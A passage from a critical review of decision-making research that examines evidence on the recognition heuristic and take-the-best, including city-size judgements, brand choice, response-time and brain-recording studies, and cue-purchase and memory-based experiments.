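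They tested this with German students who judged all 120 pairs of the 16 largest Canadian cities. They told some students to think carefully about each choice and others to decide by gut feeling. In the first experiment, 19 students chose the larger city. In the second, 37 students chose the smaller one, so those who judged by recognition had to pick the city they didn't recognise.

| | r when told to think | r when told to use intuition | p-value |
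|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the larger city | .77 | .69 | .10 |
| Choose the smaller city | .72 | .63 | .01 |

In both experiments, r was higher among students told to think than among those told to use intuition. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the intuition group hadn't just started guessing. But the evidence is weaker than the second p-value suggests, because the researchers pooled the choices within each condition, and the test treats 120 choices by one student as if they came from 120 different people. The researchers also had no group without instructions, and instead compared their results with eight earlier data sets, in which r averaged .68. They suggested that careful thought had raised reliance on recognition and that intuition had left it unchanged.

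Hilbig and colleagues also offer an explanation that involves no change of strategy. Students may be sure that they recognise Montreal but unsure whether it is a capital. If an instruction to think carefully makes them wary of doubtful facts, they will give recognition more weight but still consider the other facts. The r-model can't distinguish this from a decision to ignore those facts.

Time pressure also appears to increase reliance on recognition. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that participants chose the recognised object more often when they had to hurry. *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use* (Castela, Kellen and colleagues, 2014), a reanalysis of 16 data sets, provides similar evidence from three related conditions with 18 world cities. When answers were speeded, r was .69 for recognised cities that participants knew something about and .63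 for those they knew only by name. In the other two conditions, r was .56 and .58 for cities they knew something about, and .42 and .41 for those they knew only by name.

Hurrying and thinking carefully may both have this effect, but for different reasons. Following a gut feeling is not the same as hurrying, since the students who did so had no deadline and still took a second or more over each choice. Under a real deadline, people may have to choose before they can recall anything else. People who deliberate can recall more, but may not want the work of combining it. Hilbig cites further studies in which the heuristic described people best when the task gave them a reason to save effort. To confirm either explanation, researchers would need direct evidence of what came to mind before each choice, which none of these studies provides.

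### From judging cities to choosing products

A shopper who picks a familiar brand may also be relying on recognition, though a preference has no correct answer. In *I like what I know*, Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks (2010) tested whether shoppers ignore everything else they know about a brand. Participants learned favourable statements about some well-known brands, such as that a chocolate maker campaigned against childhood hunger, and unfavourable ones about others, such as that a company funded animal tests. They then chose between pairs of products, including chocolate, headphones and tennis racquets. In the pairs that tested the question, they recognised only one brand.

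Participants chose the recognised brand 72% of the time after a favourable statement, 63% after no statement and 55% after an unfavourable one. The unknown brands in this experiment were on average 21% cheaper. When Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks removed the prices in a second experiment, the figures were 67%, 66% and 58%. Even without any statement, participants followed recognition much less than people usually do when they judge the size of cities.

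Of the 59 participants in the two analyses, 39 chose recognised brands more often after favourable statements than after unfavourable ones, 14 did the reverse and 6 showed no difference. Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks conclude that the statements influenced most people. But each person made only about seven usable choices of each kind, so many participants whom the statements didn't influence would still show a difference by chance, equally often in either direction. If chance explains the 14 reversed results, it probably explains about 14 of the 39 as well. That leaves around 25 participants whom the statements influenced, which is less than half.

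Thoma and Williams ran a similar experiment in 2013 with quality ratings instead of statements about the companies. In *On the role of recognition in consumer choice*, Hilbig used their published data to assign each of the 62 participants to a strategy. Tallying, which weights recognition and the rating equally, fitted 24 people best (39%). The recognition heuristic fitted 10 (16%) when Hilbig allowed errors on up to 20% of choices, and 19 (31%) when he allowed up to 40%. Only one or two participants gave the rating more weight than recognition.

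People who tally have to guess when a familiar brand has a bad rating, because the two cues cancel out. As a group, the 24 participants did choose the familiar brand about half the time in such cases. But they chose Toshiba every time and Apple 82% of the time, and hardly ever chose Olympus or Shure, so they were evidently drawing on what they knew about particular brands. Hilbig accepts that his result doesn't prove that people tally, and regards it mainly as evidence against the recognition heuristic. Response times are also evidence against the heuristic, because under the looser limit on errors, even the people it fitted best took longer to choose when the rating contradicted recognition.

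These findings don't carry over directly to judgements about cities. The experimenters supplied the extra information, and in Thoma and Williams's study participants could see it while choosing, even for brands they had never heard of. Gigerenzer and Goldstein exclude both conditions from the heuristic's domain. The statements about animal tests also weren't cues in the usual sense, because someone who avoids a chocolate bar over them is acting on a different concern rather than estimating its quality.

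Recognition may also influence shoppers by changing how a product tastes to them, which has no parallel in judgements of city size. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe an experiment by Hoyer and Brown in which people tasted peanut butter from three jars. When all three contained the same peanut butter but only one had a familiar label, 75% preferred that one. They may have ignored the taste and gone by the label, or the label may have made the peanut butter taste better to them, in which case they were still using taste.

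### Does recognition come to mind first?

Pachur and Hertwig proposed in 2006 that people recognise a name before they can recall anything else about it. If so, people could often decide by recognition before recalling any other fact. In their study, participants answered considerably faster when they chose the recognised object than when they chose the other one. Older adults showed the same pattern in a later study, although they were slower overall. Memory research also supports the idea, because a feeling of familiarity generally comes before the details.

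But recognition could come first without ending the search. A person who weighs everything they know about a city will usually find that it supports the choice recognition suggests, so they can choose quickly. When a fact counts against the recognised city, they have to resolve the conflict, which takes longer. We would therefore expect this person to show the same difference in response times that Pachur and Hertwig found.

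For a more revealing comparison, Hilbig and Pohl (2009) had participants sort cities into those they didn't recognise, those they recognised only by name, and those they knew more about. If people use the recognition heuristic, they should decide fastest when they recognise just one of the two cities, because they need no other information. When they recognise both, they have to find another way to choose.

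The recognition heuristic applies only when a person recognises one of two cities and not the other. On average, the participants chose faster between a city they knew only by name and one they knew more about than between an unrecognised city and one they knew only by name. Hilbig and Pohl concluded that an evidence accumulation model describes people better than the heuristic does. In such a model, a person samples information until the evidence favours one city strongly enough, so they decide faster when the evidence is more one-sided.

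Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply, as Pachur did, that people may decide faster simply because they recognise well-known names faster, but they acknowledge that Hilbig and Pohl's third experiment addressed this problem. They also object that evidence accumulation models are flexible enough to fit almost any result. This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why people should be slower when the heuristic gives them an immediate answer.

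### When people are unsure whether they recognise a name

One possible reason people don't always follow recognition is that they are often unsure whether they recognise a name. *Threshold models of recognition and the recognition heuristic* (Erdfelder, Küpper-Tetzel and Mattern, 2011) combines the heuristic with a standard model of recognition memory. In that model, a person who reads a name is certain that they have come across it before, certain that they haven't, or uncertain, in which case they guess.

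Suppose that c is the probability of being certain about a name one has met, d is the probability of being certain about a name one hasn't met, and y is the probability of guessing "yes" when uncertain. The chances of saying "yes, I recognise it" are then:

- for a name the person has met: c + (1 − c)y
- for a name the person has not met: (1 − d)y

With c = .6, d = .5 and y = .3, a person claims to recognise 72% of the names they have met, of which 12 percentage points are lucky guesses. They also claim to recognise 15% of the names they have never met, all by guessing.

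Experiments on the recognition heuristic count a name as recognised whenever a person says "yes", however certain they are. Erdfelder and colleagues propose that people choose by the underlying memory state, not the yes-or-no answer, a rule they call the memory-state heuristic. When people are certain that they know one name and don't know the other, they should nearly always choose the first. When they are certain about only one of the names, they should favour the recognised one less strongly. When they are uncertain about both, their "yes" and "no" are only guesses, and they should choose each name about half the time. If people were never uncertain, this rule would be the same as the recognition heuristic.

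The rule could explain several awkward findings. In one of Hilbig and Pohl's experiments, people chose the recognised city in 82% of the pairs where it was larger and 76% of those where it was smaller. This difference could arise without further knowledge if faintly familiar names tend to belong to smaller cities. The rule could also explain Hilbig and Pohl's response times, because someone who knows more about a city is more likely to be certain that they recognise it.

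Erdfelder and colleagues tested the idea with 161 people, who said which of 100 German company shares they recognised and chose which share in each of 50 pairs to invest in. Uncertain people need time to guess, so a slow answer about recognition should indicate uncertainty. Participants chose the recognised share in 78.5% of pairs when they had recognised it quickly and 74.3% when they had recognised it slowly. They chose it in 79.5% of pairs when they had been quick to say that they didn't recognise the other share and 73.3% when they had been slow. After a slow answer of either kind, they also took about a quarter to a third of a second longer to choose.

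Earlier researchers had found that people follow recognition more when it comes quickly. The effect of being slow to reject the other name was a new prediction. Both effects are small, but dividing answers into fast and slow only roughly separates certain answers from uncertain ones.

Another part of the experiment is less convincing. Erdfelder and colleagues told some participants that 60% of the names were well known and others that 40% were. The first group said "yes" to more names, presumably because they guessed "yes" more often. If people choose by memory state, what they were told should not affect their investments, and the proportion of successful investments was indeed about the same in both groups. But participants picked the more successful share only 47% to 49% of the time. Because they performed at chance level, their success rate would have stayed the same even if the groups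 had chosen quite differently.

The chance-level results are also relevant to the evaluation stage. Recognition didn't help these participants pick successful shares, yet they chose the recognised one about three quarters of the time. Most of them rated their knowledge of shares as bad or very bad. They may have believed that successful companies are better known, and they couldn't find out during the experiment that this belief wasn't helping.

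Castela and colleagues tested the memory-state heuristic with the r\*-model, a more detailed version of the r-model that has separate values of r for recognised cities that people know something about and for those they know only by name. If people follow the recognition heuristic as first stated, the two values should be equal. If further knowledge makes people rely less on recognition, r should be lower for the cities they know something about. The memory-state heuristic predicts a higher r for these cities, because people are more often certain of recognising them.

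Averaged over the 16 data sets, r was .77 for the cities people knew more about and .57 for the others. In 12 of the sets, the best model had both a higher r and a higher recognition validity for the better-known cities, as the memory-state heuristic predicts. In three more, only r was higher. In the remaining set, where participants had to answer quickly, the best model had a single r for both kinds of city. Perhaps they had too little time to recall anything that would distinguish a city they knew more about from one they knew only by name.

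Castela and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea that people combine recognition with further knowledge. This conclusion is too strong, because r also includes choices in which people considered other facts and found that these agreed with recognition. People who know a lot about a city often know things that make it seem large, so r could be higher for well-known cities whether or not people use this knowledge.

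The lower figure is harder to explain without uncertainty. Participants said they knew nothing about these cities except the name, yet they judged by something other than recognition in an estimated 43% of the pairs. Guessing when they were unsure whether they recognized a name would produce this result. But they must also have had some other hint, perhaps how quickly each name seemed familiar, because they were right 61% of the time when choosing between two cities they knew only by name.

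### What brain recordings can add

Volz and colleagues (2006) looked for the evaluation stage in the brain. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe the study, participants in a scanner answered two kinds of question, such as whether they had heard of Modena and whether Milan or Modena has more people. Both kinds activated the precuneus, which other studies have linked to confidence in recognition. The population questions also activated a part of the frontal cortex that researchers have linked to evaluative judgements and thinking about oneself.

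Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that this extra activity could come from the evaluation stage. It does show that people do more than recognise a name when they judge which city is larger. But that judgment involves comparing the two cities and choosing one, and may also involve weighing other facts about Milan. Any of these steps could activate an area involved in evaluation.

Other researchers have recorded brain waves, which show more precisely when brain activity occurs. They distinguish familiarity, a quick sense of having met something before, from recollection, the slower recall of details. Familiarity is associated with a change in scalp voltage from about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, and recollection with a change from about 500 to 800 milliseconds. If people who choose a recognised city relied only on familiarity, this would support the claim that they ignore what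 they could recall.

Rosburg, Mecklinger and Frings recorded these signals in 2011 while people compared well-known cities with little-known ones. The signals for the two groups of names differed in both time windows, and a statistical model could predict people's choices from the early window alone. But Schwikert and Curran point out in *Familiarity and Recollection in Heuristic Decision Making* that the study didn't test whether the later window alone would have predicted choices just as well. Moreover, people usually choose well-known cities, so any signal that separates well-known names from little-known ones will help predict their choices, whatever strategy they use.

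Schwikert and Curran recorded brain waves during a similar task and found markedly different signals depending on whether people recognised one city or both. In a second experiment, they measured what participants remembered about each city. They concluded that people rely on familiarity when they recognise only one city, and that recollection plays a part when they recognise both.

Brain-wave evidence that familiarity comes before recollection gives some support to the recognition heuristic, since recalling facts about a city is a form of recollection. But it cannot show that people ignore those facts. The students who judged Canadian cities took between 1 and 1.6 seconds on average, well after recollection usually occurs, so they could have recalled further facts before choosing.

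### Does checking recognition require the search it was meant to avoid?

Oppenheimer objects that people who first consider what they know about a city are no longer judging by a single cue. If so, the heuristic may not save them any effort either.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein answer that a person who uses the heuristic ignores other cues but may still use information about how valid recognition is. For example, the person may use the knowledge that large cities are generally better known, but ignores whether Brighton has an airport. The evidence on adaptation makes this reply reasonable. People seem to judge the value of recognition for a subject as a whole, and they could do this once, before the first pair, then apply the judgement to every later pair. Hilbig, Scholl and Pohl, though critical of the heuristic, think this first judgement may also be intuitive and quick.

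The memory-state heuristic would allow a second check that takes little effort. A person who feels unsure whether they have heard a place's name can rely less on recognition without recalling anything about the place.

Neither check would lead people to reject a name like Chernobyl, which they are certain they have heard of. To reject it, they have to remember the nuclear accident, so the objection holds in such cases, no matter how easily the accident comes to mind.

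If proponents limited the evaluation stage to judgements about a whole subject, their theory would predict that people rely equally on recognition for every pair within that subject, apart from slips and uncertain memories. Choices like those about Chernobyl would then count against the theory. If they allow a fresh evaluation of each name, they can explain these choices but lose much of the simplicity that made the heuristic attractive. Gigerenzer and Goldstein do not specify which they mean, and say that researchers do not yet understand well how the evaluation works.

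## Do people use take-the-best when the information is in front of them?

When people can't use recognition to choose between two objects, they may turn to take-the-best. Researchers have mostly tested this rule with unfamiliar objects, such as invented companies. They display the cue values on a screen or sell them one at a time, so they know which facts each person had.

Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, ran four experiments with 210 participants. He distinguished the strong claim that everybody uses take-the-best from the weaker claim that some people do. After the first experiment, he rejected the strong claim and then asked how many people use the rule and what leads them to use it. To classify participants, he ran a regression on each person's choices and checked which strategy would produce the resulting weights.

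In the second experiment, 40 participants judged which of two extraterrestrial cultures was more civilised. They practised for 200 trials to learn roughly how valid each of four yes-or-no cues was, then made 120 choices with all the cue values in view. Bröder classified 11 participants (28%) as users of take-the-best. He had expected more users in a condition where the best cue outweighed all the others together, but the numbers in the two conditions (7 and 4 out of 20) did not differ reliably.

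Kim's (2008) simulations of this experiment, in *An Analysis of Ecological and Social Rationality*, may explain why the groups differed so little. Take-the-best was right more often than tallying in both conditions (84% against 73%, and 80% against 76%), so neither group had reason to prefer tallying. But if people select the strategy that suits the task, these results also make 28% look low.

The 40 participants in the third experiment played stockbrokers and predicted which of two shares would be more profitable. A correct prediction earned 1,000 units of an invented currency, and participants could buy up to four facts about the companies, such as whether each had financial reserves. Bröder classified 13 of 20 participants (65%) as users of take-the-best when a fact cost 100 units, and 8 of 20 (40%) when it cost 10. The difference was not significant at the usual level (p = .11), but Bröder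 had set a laxer threshold because the sample was so small. The contrast was clearer in the last experiment, where about 65% of participants were users when information was expensive and about 15% when it was cheap or free, according to *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003).

Bröder told the stockbrokers how valid each fact was and sold the facts only in order, from most to least valid, so nobody could break the search rule. Someone who has just bought the best available fact may also be more inclined to stop searching.

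### Selling the cues in any order

Newell and Shanks kept the share market but let people buy cues in any order, at 1p each, and recorded every purchase. Participants first practised on 60 pairs with all the cues displayed, then made 120 predictions for which they had to buy any cues they wanted to see. In the first experiment, a correct prediction earned some participants 5p and others 10p. In the second, participants also received a hint about which cues were most useful. In these two experiments, chance partly decided which share did better, so even a share with every cue in its favour sometimes lost. In the third, the share with the stronger evidence always won.

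Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003) then varied the number of cues, as Kim reports. They offered six cues in one experiment, expecting a more complex task to push people towards a simpler strategy. They offered only two in the other, to reduce the temptation to keep looking.

In the table, "extra purchase" means buying another cue after finding one that distinguished the two shares. The last column counts people who bought cues in order of validity and rarely made extra purchases. To be counted in the six-cue and two-cue experiments, they also had to choose the share that the distinguishing cue favoured.

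| Experiment | Trials with an extra purchase | People who followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four cues, no hint, 5p prize | 15% | 1 of 8 |
| Four cues, no hint, 10p prize | 64% | 0 of 8 |
| Four cues, hint | 44% | 4 of 12 |
| Four cues, hint, no element of chance | 25% | 11 of 24 |
| Six cues, hint | 20% | 8 of 24 |
| Two cues, hint | 11% | 8 of 24 |

Altogether, 32 of the 100 participants behaved as take-the-best requires.

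People followed the search rule fairly well once they knew the order of the cues, but had great trouble working out the order for themselves. Without a hint, only 1 of 16 participants both bought the cues in order of validity and ranked them correctly afterwards, and this person guessed without buying anything on 68% of the trials. (The one follower in the first row of the table swapped the last two cues, whose validities were .70 and .69.) With a hint, 8 of 12 participants in the second experiment and 16 of 24 in the third did both. The first experiment was hard because the validities ranged only from .80 to .69 and participants had just 60 practice trials.

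Even people who learn a good order may not be searching by validity. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, describe a later experiment in which Newell and three colleagues gave participants more practice. These participants tended to search by "success", the share of right answers a person would get by using one cue alone and guessing when it didn't distinguish the objects. A cue's success is dv + (1 − d)/2, where v is its validity and d is the share of pairs it distinguishes. A national capital cue with a validity of 1.00 that distinguishes 2% of pairs has a success of .51. A cue with a validity of .70 that distinguishes half the pairs has a success of .60, so a person searching by success would check it first. In Newell and Shanks's experiments, every cue distinguished half the pairs, so searching by success and searching by validity gave the same order.

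The evidence for the stopping rule was weaker. In the second experiment, participants bought another cue after finding one that distinguished between the shares on 44% of trials, with individual rates from 2% to 82%. When asked about this, some said they had lost confidence in a single cue after seeing well-supported shares do badly. Newell and Shanks therefore removed the element of chance in the third experiment. Extra purchases fell, but a quarter of the participants who knew the order of the cues still made them on 44% to 81% of trials.

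These purchases cost more than they were worth. In the first two experiments, once the best cue had distinguished the two shares, buying all three remaining cues would raise the chance of a correct prediction by about three percentage points. That was worth about 0.15p when the prize was 5p and 0.3p when it was 10p, but the cues cost 3p. In the third experiment, Newell and Shanks calculated that over the 120 trials someone using take-the-best would earn £3.50, someone guessing throughout £3.00, and someone buying every cue £1.20. One participant who bought every cue earned 75p. Another, who never bought an unnecessary cue, was equally accurate and earned £3.47.

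Most people chose as the decision rule predicts. Kim reports that choices violated the rule on 11% of trials in both the six-cue and the two-cue experiments. Newell and Shanks tested the rule with eight pairs of shares for which take-the-best gives the wrong answer, such as 1000 against 0111. When participants had to buy the cues, they avoided the predicted mistake on only 1.5 of the eight pairs on average, and 11 of the 24 participants made it every time. When the same people later saw these pairs on paper with all the cue values filled in, they avoided the mistake on about four of the eight, and only two people made it every time.

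Newell and Shanks report 75% adherence in the third experiment, which is higher than the figure in the table. They count only the 16 participants who bought and ranked the cues correctly, and include one who guessed on 86% of the trials. Of all 24 participants, 11 (46%) followed both the search and the stopping rules.

Even this count depends on how many extra purchases to allow. Newell and Shanks accepted them on up to 19% of trials. The 15 people whose behaviour otherwise fitted take-the-best made extra purchases on 5% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 7%, and the limit is two standard deviations above that average. This is rather circular, because the limit is based on people already classified as users. With a limit of 5%, the number of followers drops from 4 to 1 in the second experiment and from 11 to 9 in the third.

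### Why extra search counts when the choice fits

In the two-cue experiment, participants could gain nothing by buying the second cue once the first had distinguished the shares, because the second cue was less valid and could not outweigh the first. According to Bröder and Newell, 38% of participants bought it anyway. A person who does this will still choose as take-the-best predicts, so a researcher who recorded only choices would count that person as using the heuristic.

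But stopping early is central to the theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote in 1996 that their rules "neither look up nor integrate all information". A person who always looks up everything saves no search effort, whatever they choose afterwards. Kim considers the stopping rule the most important of the three. Someone who stops at the first difference is still deciding for one reason, even if they search in an unusual order, whereas someone who keeps looking may be combining several.

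Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage object that people who acquire information do not necessarily use it. Newell and Shanks accept this in principle, but can think of no reason why participants would pay for facts they had no intention of using. Their answer is convincing as far as it goes. However, a participant might buy a second cue for reassurance and then follow the first one whatever the second turned out to be. The purchase is therefore good evidence that a person did not stop as take-the-best requires, but does not show that they added up the cues. (Evidence accumulation models offer another explanation of the extra search.)

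Other studies suggest that later cues have some influence. Pachur cites three in which people's choices fitted take-the-best, but their response times and confidence still varied with cues ranked below the first one that distinguished between the options.

Of the 36 participants in the second and third experiments, 22 said their strategy was mainly or wholly take-the-best, and the other 14 said it was mainly or wholly something else. Most of these descriptions matched the participants' purchases, with two clear exceptions in the second experiment and three in the third. Many of those who kept buying therefore knew they were doing so, and the extra purchases were not just accidental clicks.

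### Costs, rewards and habits

When Newell and Shanks doubled the prize for a right prediction, participants bought an average of 2.5 cues per trial instead of 1.4, and they made extra purchases on 64% of trials instead of 15%. Like Bröder's results, this suggests that people search less when information costs more relative to the reward. But the extra cues wasted money at either prize. Bröder and Newell acknowledge that participants who bought fewer cues may have been stingy because information seemed expensive, without working out which strategy would be profitable.

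Bröder and his colleagues kept the price of a cue the same and varied how much additional information improved earnings. Across 11 experimental conditions, the share of people whose choices fitted take-the-best correlated at .83 with how well the rule paid compared with a weighted-additive strategy. Differences in payoff therefore account for about two thirds of the variation between conditions. This is the best evidence that people select take-the-best because it suits the task, since the price of information was constant and can't explain the correlation. But in every condition, a sizeable minority used the less profitable strategy.

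People may learn from feedback which strategy works best. In four studies, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) gave participants feedback on their choices. After enough practice, the best-performing strategy also best predicted those choices. Bröder and Newell report that in this work, as in several of their own studies, people at first preferred to use all the information rather than follow take-the-best. They suspect that people have to learn that it is safe to ignore some of the information.

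Prior learning can also keep people from switching to a better strategy. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer changed the payoffs after 80 trials, by which time participants had settled into a strategy. Most kept using it even though another would now earn more. A hint about the change helped only a little, and so did a switch to a similar but different task. Those who had learned to use all the cues were somewhat more reluctant to change than those who had learned to use take-the-best.

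A hint about the order of the cues had mixed effects in Newell and Shanks's second experiment. When the prize was 5p, it raised the share of participants who followed take-the-best from 1 of 8 to 4 of 12. But participants also made extra purchases on 44% of trials, compared with 15% in the first experiment. Newell and Shanks think the hint made every cue sound worth buying. In the first experiment, some participants had decided certain cues were useless and never bought them, or had given up and guessed.

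Time pressure makes people search more selectively. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999) had participants choose the most profitable of four companies, using six cues. Under high time pressure, participants looked up less information and concentrated more on the most valid cues. They also tended to compare the companies on one cue at a time instead of studying one company after another. People using take-the-best would search this way, but so would people using other strategies, such as eliminating companies cue by cue until only one remains. People who run out of time may also be forced to search less, so Bröder and Newell regard these results as rather weak evidence that people select strategies to suit the task.

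Kim found less evidence of adaptation. Each participant in his version of the share task made 180 choices. Changing the charge for information did not significantly affect how often people used take-the-best, and neither did making the best cue outweigh the rest. Only rewriting the instructions so that using the rule no longer went against a social norm had a significant effect. Some people in share-market experiments may therefore buy every cue because they think a responsible investor should.

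### Is it hard to add up cues that you can see?

Bröder and Newell describe a share-market experiment by Bröder and Eichler in which users of take-the-best scored slightly higher on an intelligence test than people who combined the cues. If people used take-the-best to save mental effort, we would expect the opposite, because those with less capacity should use it more. Take-the-best happened to earn about 10% more in that experiment. Bröder (2003) found the same small difference in test scores in two further experiments in which the payoffs favoured the rule.

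Bröder and Schiffer then reduced people's capacity directly. While choosing between shares, half the participants also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. Take-the-best again yielded slightly higher earnings. It fitted the choices of 60% of the undistracted participants but only 26% of the distracted ones, and the others were classified as combining the cues.

Bröder and Newell conclude that combining a few visible cues takes little more effort than using one. They think finding out which strategy works best is harder, and that intelligence and undivided attention help with that step. Their interpretation accounts for both sets of results but weakens one of the main arguments for take-the-best. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have often presented simple heuristics as the realistic alternative to calculations beyond human capacity, but people can apparently combine four yes-or-no cues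 on a screen even while doing a second task, counting nines.

This conclusion may not hold when there are more cues. Bröder and Newell's experiments used at most three options and six cues, nearly all of them yes-or-no, and they expect more complex tasks to take more mental effort. Pachur reviewed studies with displayed information and found that the proportion of people classified as using a noncompensatory strategy ranged from 0% to 81%. The high proportions tended to come from studies with many cues, and from studies that showed each cue in a different way, such as the colour of an insect's body and the shape of its eyes, instead of in a column of pluses and minuses.

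Pachur suggests that people can take in up to about four items at a glance (subitizing), but have to count larger numbers, which is slower and takes more effort. He tested this in two experiments that varied the number of cues and the type of symbol used to code them, and he used both choices and response times to classify people by strategy. More people used a noncompensatory strategy when there were more cues, but the type of symbol made no difference. Those who tried to combine eight cues were rather slow and made many errors.

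The six-cue experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks seems to conflict with this, since the proportion of people who followed take-the-best was no higher than with two cues. But their participants bought the cues one by one, so they never faced a full screen of information. Newell and Shanks's paper test also fits Pachur's explanation, because people moved away from take-the-best when all four cues were free and visible at once.

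### Burglars, police officers and students

Most of these participants were students, or members of a university, facing an unfamiliar task. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2009) compared graduate students with people who had practical experience of burglary, namely convicted burglars and police officers. They asked each group which of two houses was more likely to be burgled, and described each house by eight cues, including its location and whether it looked cared for. Take-the-best fit the choices of the burglars and police officers best, while a weighted-additive strategy fit the students' choices best.

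The number of cues can't explain this difference, because all three groups saw the same eight. Experience might explain it, if burglars and police officers have learned which feature matters most and that they can ignore the rest. But the groups also differed in age, education and many other ways. Pachur notes that the study compared strategies by the proportion of choices each predicted correctly, a measure with the same weakness as the adherence rate. Nobody recorded which features the burglars looked at or when they stopped looking.

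Pachur and Marinello obtained a similar result with airport customs officers in 2013. The officers read profiles of passengers, with details such as age, flight origin and amount of luggage, and decided whom to search. Take-the-best described almost two thirds of the officers better than a compensatory strategy did, but a compensatory strategy better described most of the novices in a comparison group. This makes it less likely that the burglary result was a fluke, but it doesn't prove that expertise was the cause, since customs officers and novices may differ in more than experience.

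### Does the theory cover displayed information?

Proponents' general reply to the unfavourable results is that "experiments in which search is obviated are unsuitable" for testing heuristics based on limited search, as Gigerenzer and Todd wrote in 1999 (quoted by Pachur). Newell and Shanks agree, and say Bröder's first two experiments were therefore not a completely fair test of take-the-best.

The reply doesn't apply to the experiments in which people bought cues. Participants had to search, each cue cost money, and they earned the most by stopping at the first cue that distinguished the options. If people use take-the-best to avoid the cost of search, these conditions should have favored it. Newell and Shanks consider it a real problem that they could find no circumstances, however restricted, in which nearly everyone used the rule.

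Defenders can answer that they never expected everyone to use take-the-best. Kim quotes Todd and colleagues, who in 2000 called for methods sensitive to "individual differences" in the use of heuristics. This is consistent with a toolbox of several strategies but leaves the differences unexplained. Bröder and his colleagues tried 15 plausible personality dimensions, and none predicted which strategy a person would prefer. According to Newell and Shanks, the theory also assumes that the environment determines which strategy people select, yet their participants behaved very differently from one another in the same environment.

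If proponents exclude studies that displayed the information, they lose favourable results as well as unfavourable ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, maintain that competitive tests have provided evidence that people use heuristics adaptively. Much of the evidence for adaptive use of take-the-best comes from share-market tasks with cues on a screen, and the burglars and customs officers also had all the information in front of them.

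Gigerenzer and Goldstein originally restricted the rules more narrowly than Gigerenzer and Todd did, to cues that people have to recall. Buying a cue for a penny resembles the effort of remembering it in some ways, but a buyer knows what each cue costs and can always get it. Someone trying to remember whether a city has a football team may recall nothing, or may recall a less valid cue first.

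## Do people use take-the-best when they must recall the information?

Gigerenzer and Todd argued in 1999 that recalling facts takes effort, so people should use simple rules more often when they work from memory than when they can read the facts off a screen. Proponents also claim that once one fact settles the choice, people don't retrieve others. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* gives the example of someone who recalls that Milan is a state capital and Modena is not. This person chooses Milan, and "other cues are not activated".

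To test these claims, an experimenter has to know which facts a person has in memory, so Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer taught participants the facts.

### A murder case learned by heart

Bröder and Schiffer (2003), in *'Take The Best' versus simultaneous feature matching*, invented a case in which someone has killed a famous singer, presumably one of his former girlfriends. Participants help to find the murderer in four steps:

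1. They learn about ten suspects. The screen shows a suspect's name and portrait, and participants try to reproduce four facts about her, such as the breed of her dog and the type of her jacket. They receive feedback and continue until they get 90% of the facts right.
2. They learn what witnesses saw at the scene. Four witnesses may agree that the murderer had a spaniel, and only two that she wore leather trousers. The more witnesses agree on a cue, the more valid it is.
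3. They see the suspects in pairs and decide which of the two is more likely to be the murderer. Only the names and portraits are on the screen, so they have to recall the facts.
4. They take a final memory test, which shows whether they still know the facts.

The order of the first two steps matters because participants who knew about the spaniel from the start could form an opinion of each suspect while learning about that suspect, and later recall that opinion instead of the facts.

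Bröder and Schiffer then classified each participant by their choices. Platzer and Bröder (2012) reused the same suspects in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, and point out that only 8 of the 45 possible pairs distinguish take-the-best from both tallying and the weighted-additive strategy. In one of these pairs, one suspect matches the witnesses' description only on the best cue, and the other matches on the remaining three.

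The table also includes a later experiment from Bröder and Schiffer (2006), in *Stimulus format and working memory in fast and frugal strategy selection*.

| Experiment | Participants | Classified as users of take-the-best |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, first | 50 | 72% with a distracting second task, 56% without (64% overall) |
| 2003, second | 50 | 44% when recalling the facts, 20% with the facts on screen |
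| 2003, third | 50 | 64% after learning words, 64% after learning separate pictures |
| 2003, fourth | 114 | 47% after learning words, 26% after learning whole pictures |
| 2006 | 151 | 70% after learning words, 36% after learning whole pictures |

Take-the-best was common in these experiments, but it fitted a clear majority of people only in some conditions. Across all five experiments, the method classified 198 of 415 people (48%) as using take-the-best. Only the second experiment directly compares recalled with displayed facts. Its result supports Gigerenzer and Todd, but the difference is only six people, with about 25 in each group.

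The distracting tasks provide further support. Distraction had made people less likely to use take-the-best when the facts were on a screen, but Bröder and Newell report that it made people more likely to use it in the 2006 experiment, which required recalling the facts. They conclude that retrieving facts takes effort, so people already using their memory for another task stop searching sooner.

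### Do response times reveal a search?

Choices alone can't distinguish take-the-best from a weighted sum dominated by the best cue, so in 2007 Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier compared how long people took to decide. People using take-the-best should take longer when they have to retrieve more cues, while people who always retrieve all four should take about the same time on every pair.

They reanalysed the response times from all five experiments. Each further cue added an average of about 1.3 seconds for people classified as users of take-the-best, but only about half a second for people who tallied and a quarter of a second for those who used the weighted-additive strategy or guessed.

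The response times are better evidence than the choices alone because they were not used to classify people. If the method had mislabelled people who were weighing all the facts, there would be no obvious reason for their response times to follow the steps of take-the-best.

The slow pairs may also have taken longer because the suspects were harder to tell apart, since two suspects who differ only on the last cue match on all the others. Bröder and Gaissmaier therefore estimated the effects of search length and similarity together. For users of take-the-best, each extra step in the search added 1.08 seconds and each additional matching cue added 0.37 seconds. For people who tallied, similarity seemed to matter more, though that difference was not quite significant.

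This check doesn't exclude every rival strategy, because it counts matching cues without weighting them. Suppose someone weighs all the cues at once, with weights of 1, .5, .25 and .125, and takes longer when the two totals are close. The suspects' totals can differ by as much as 1.875 if the best cue distinguishes them, but differ by .125 if only the last cue does. This person would make the same choices as a user of take-the-best and would also be slower, on average, when the first difference comes late. A person could also retrieve cues in order of validity and stop once the remaining ones could no longer change the answer. Bröder and Gaissmaier suggest this to explain why response times also rose slightly for people who seemed to combine the cues.

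### Did the lessons create the order of search?

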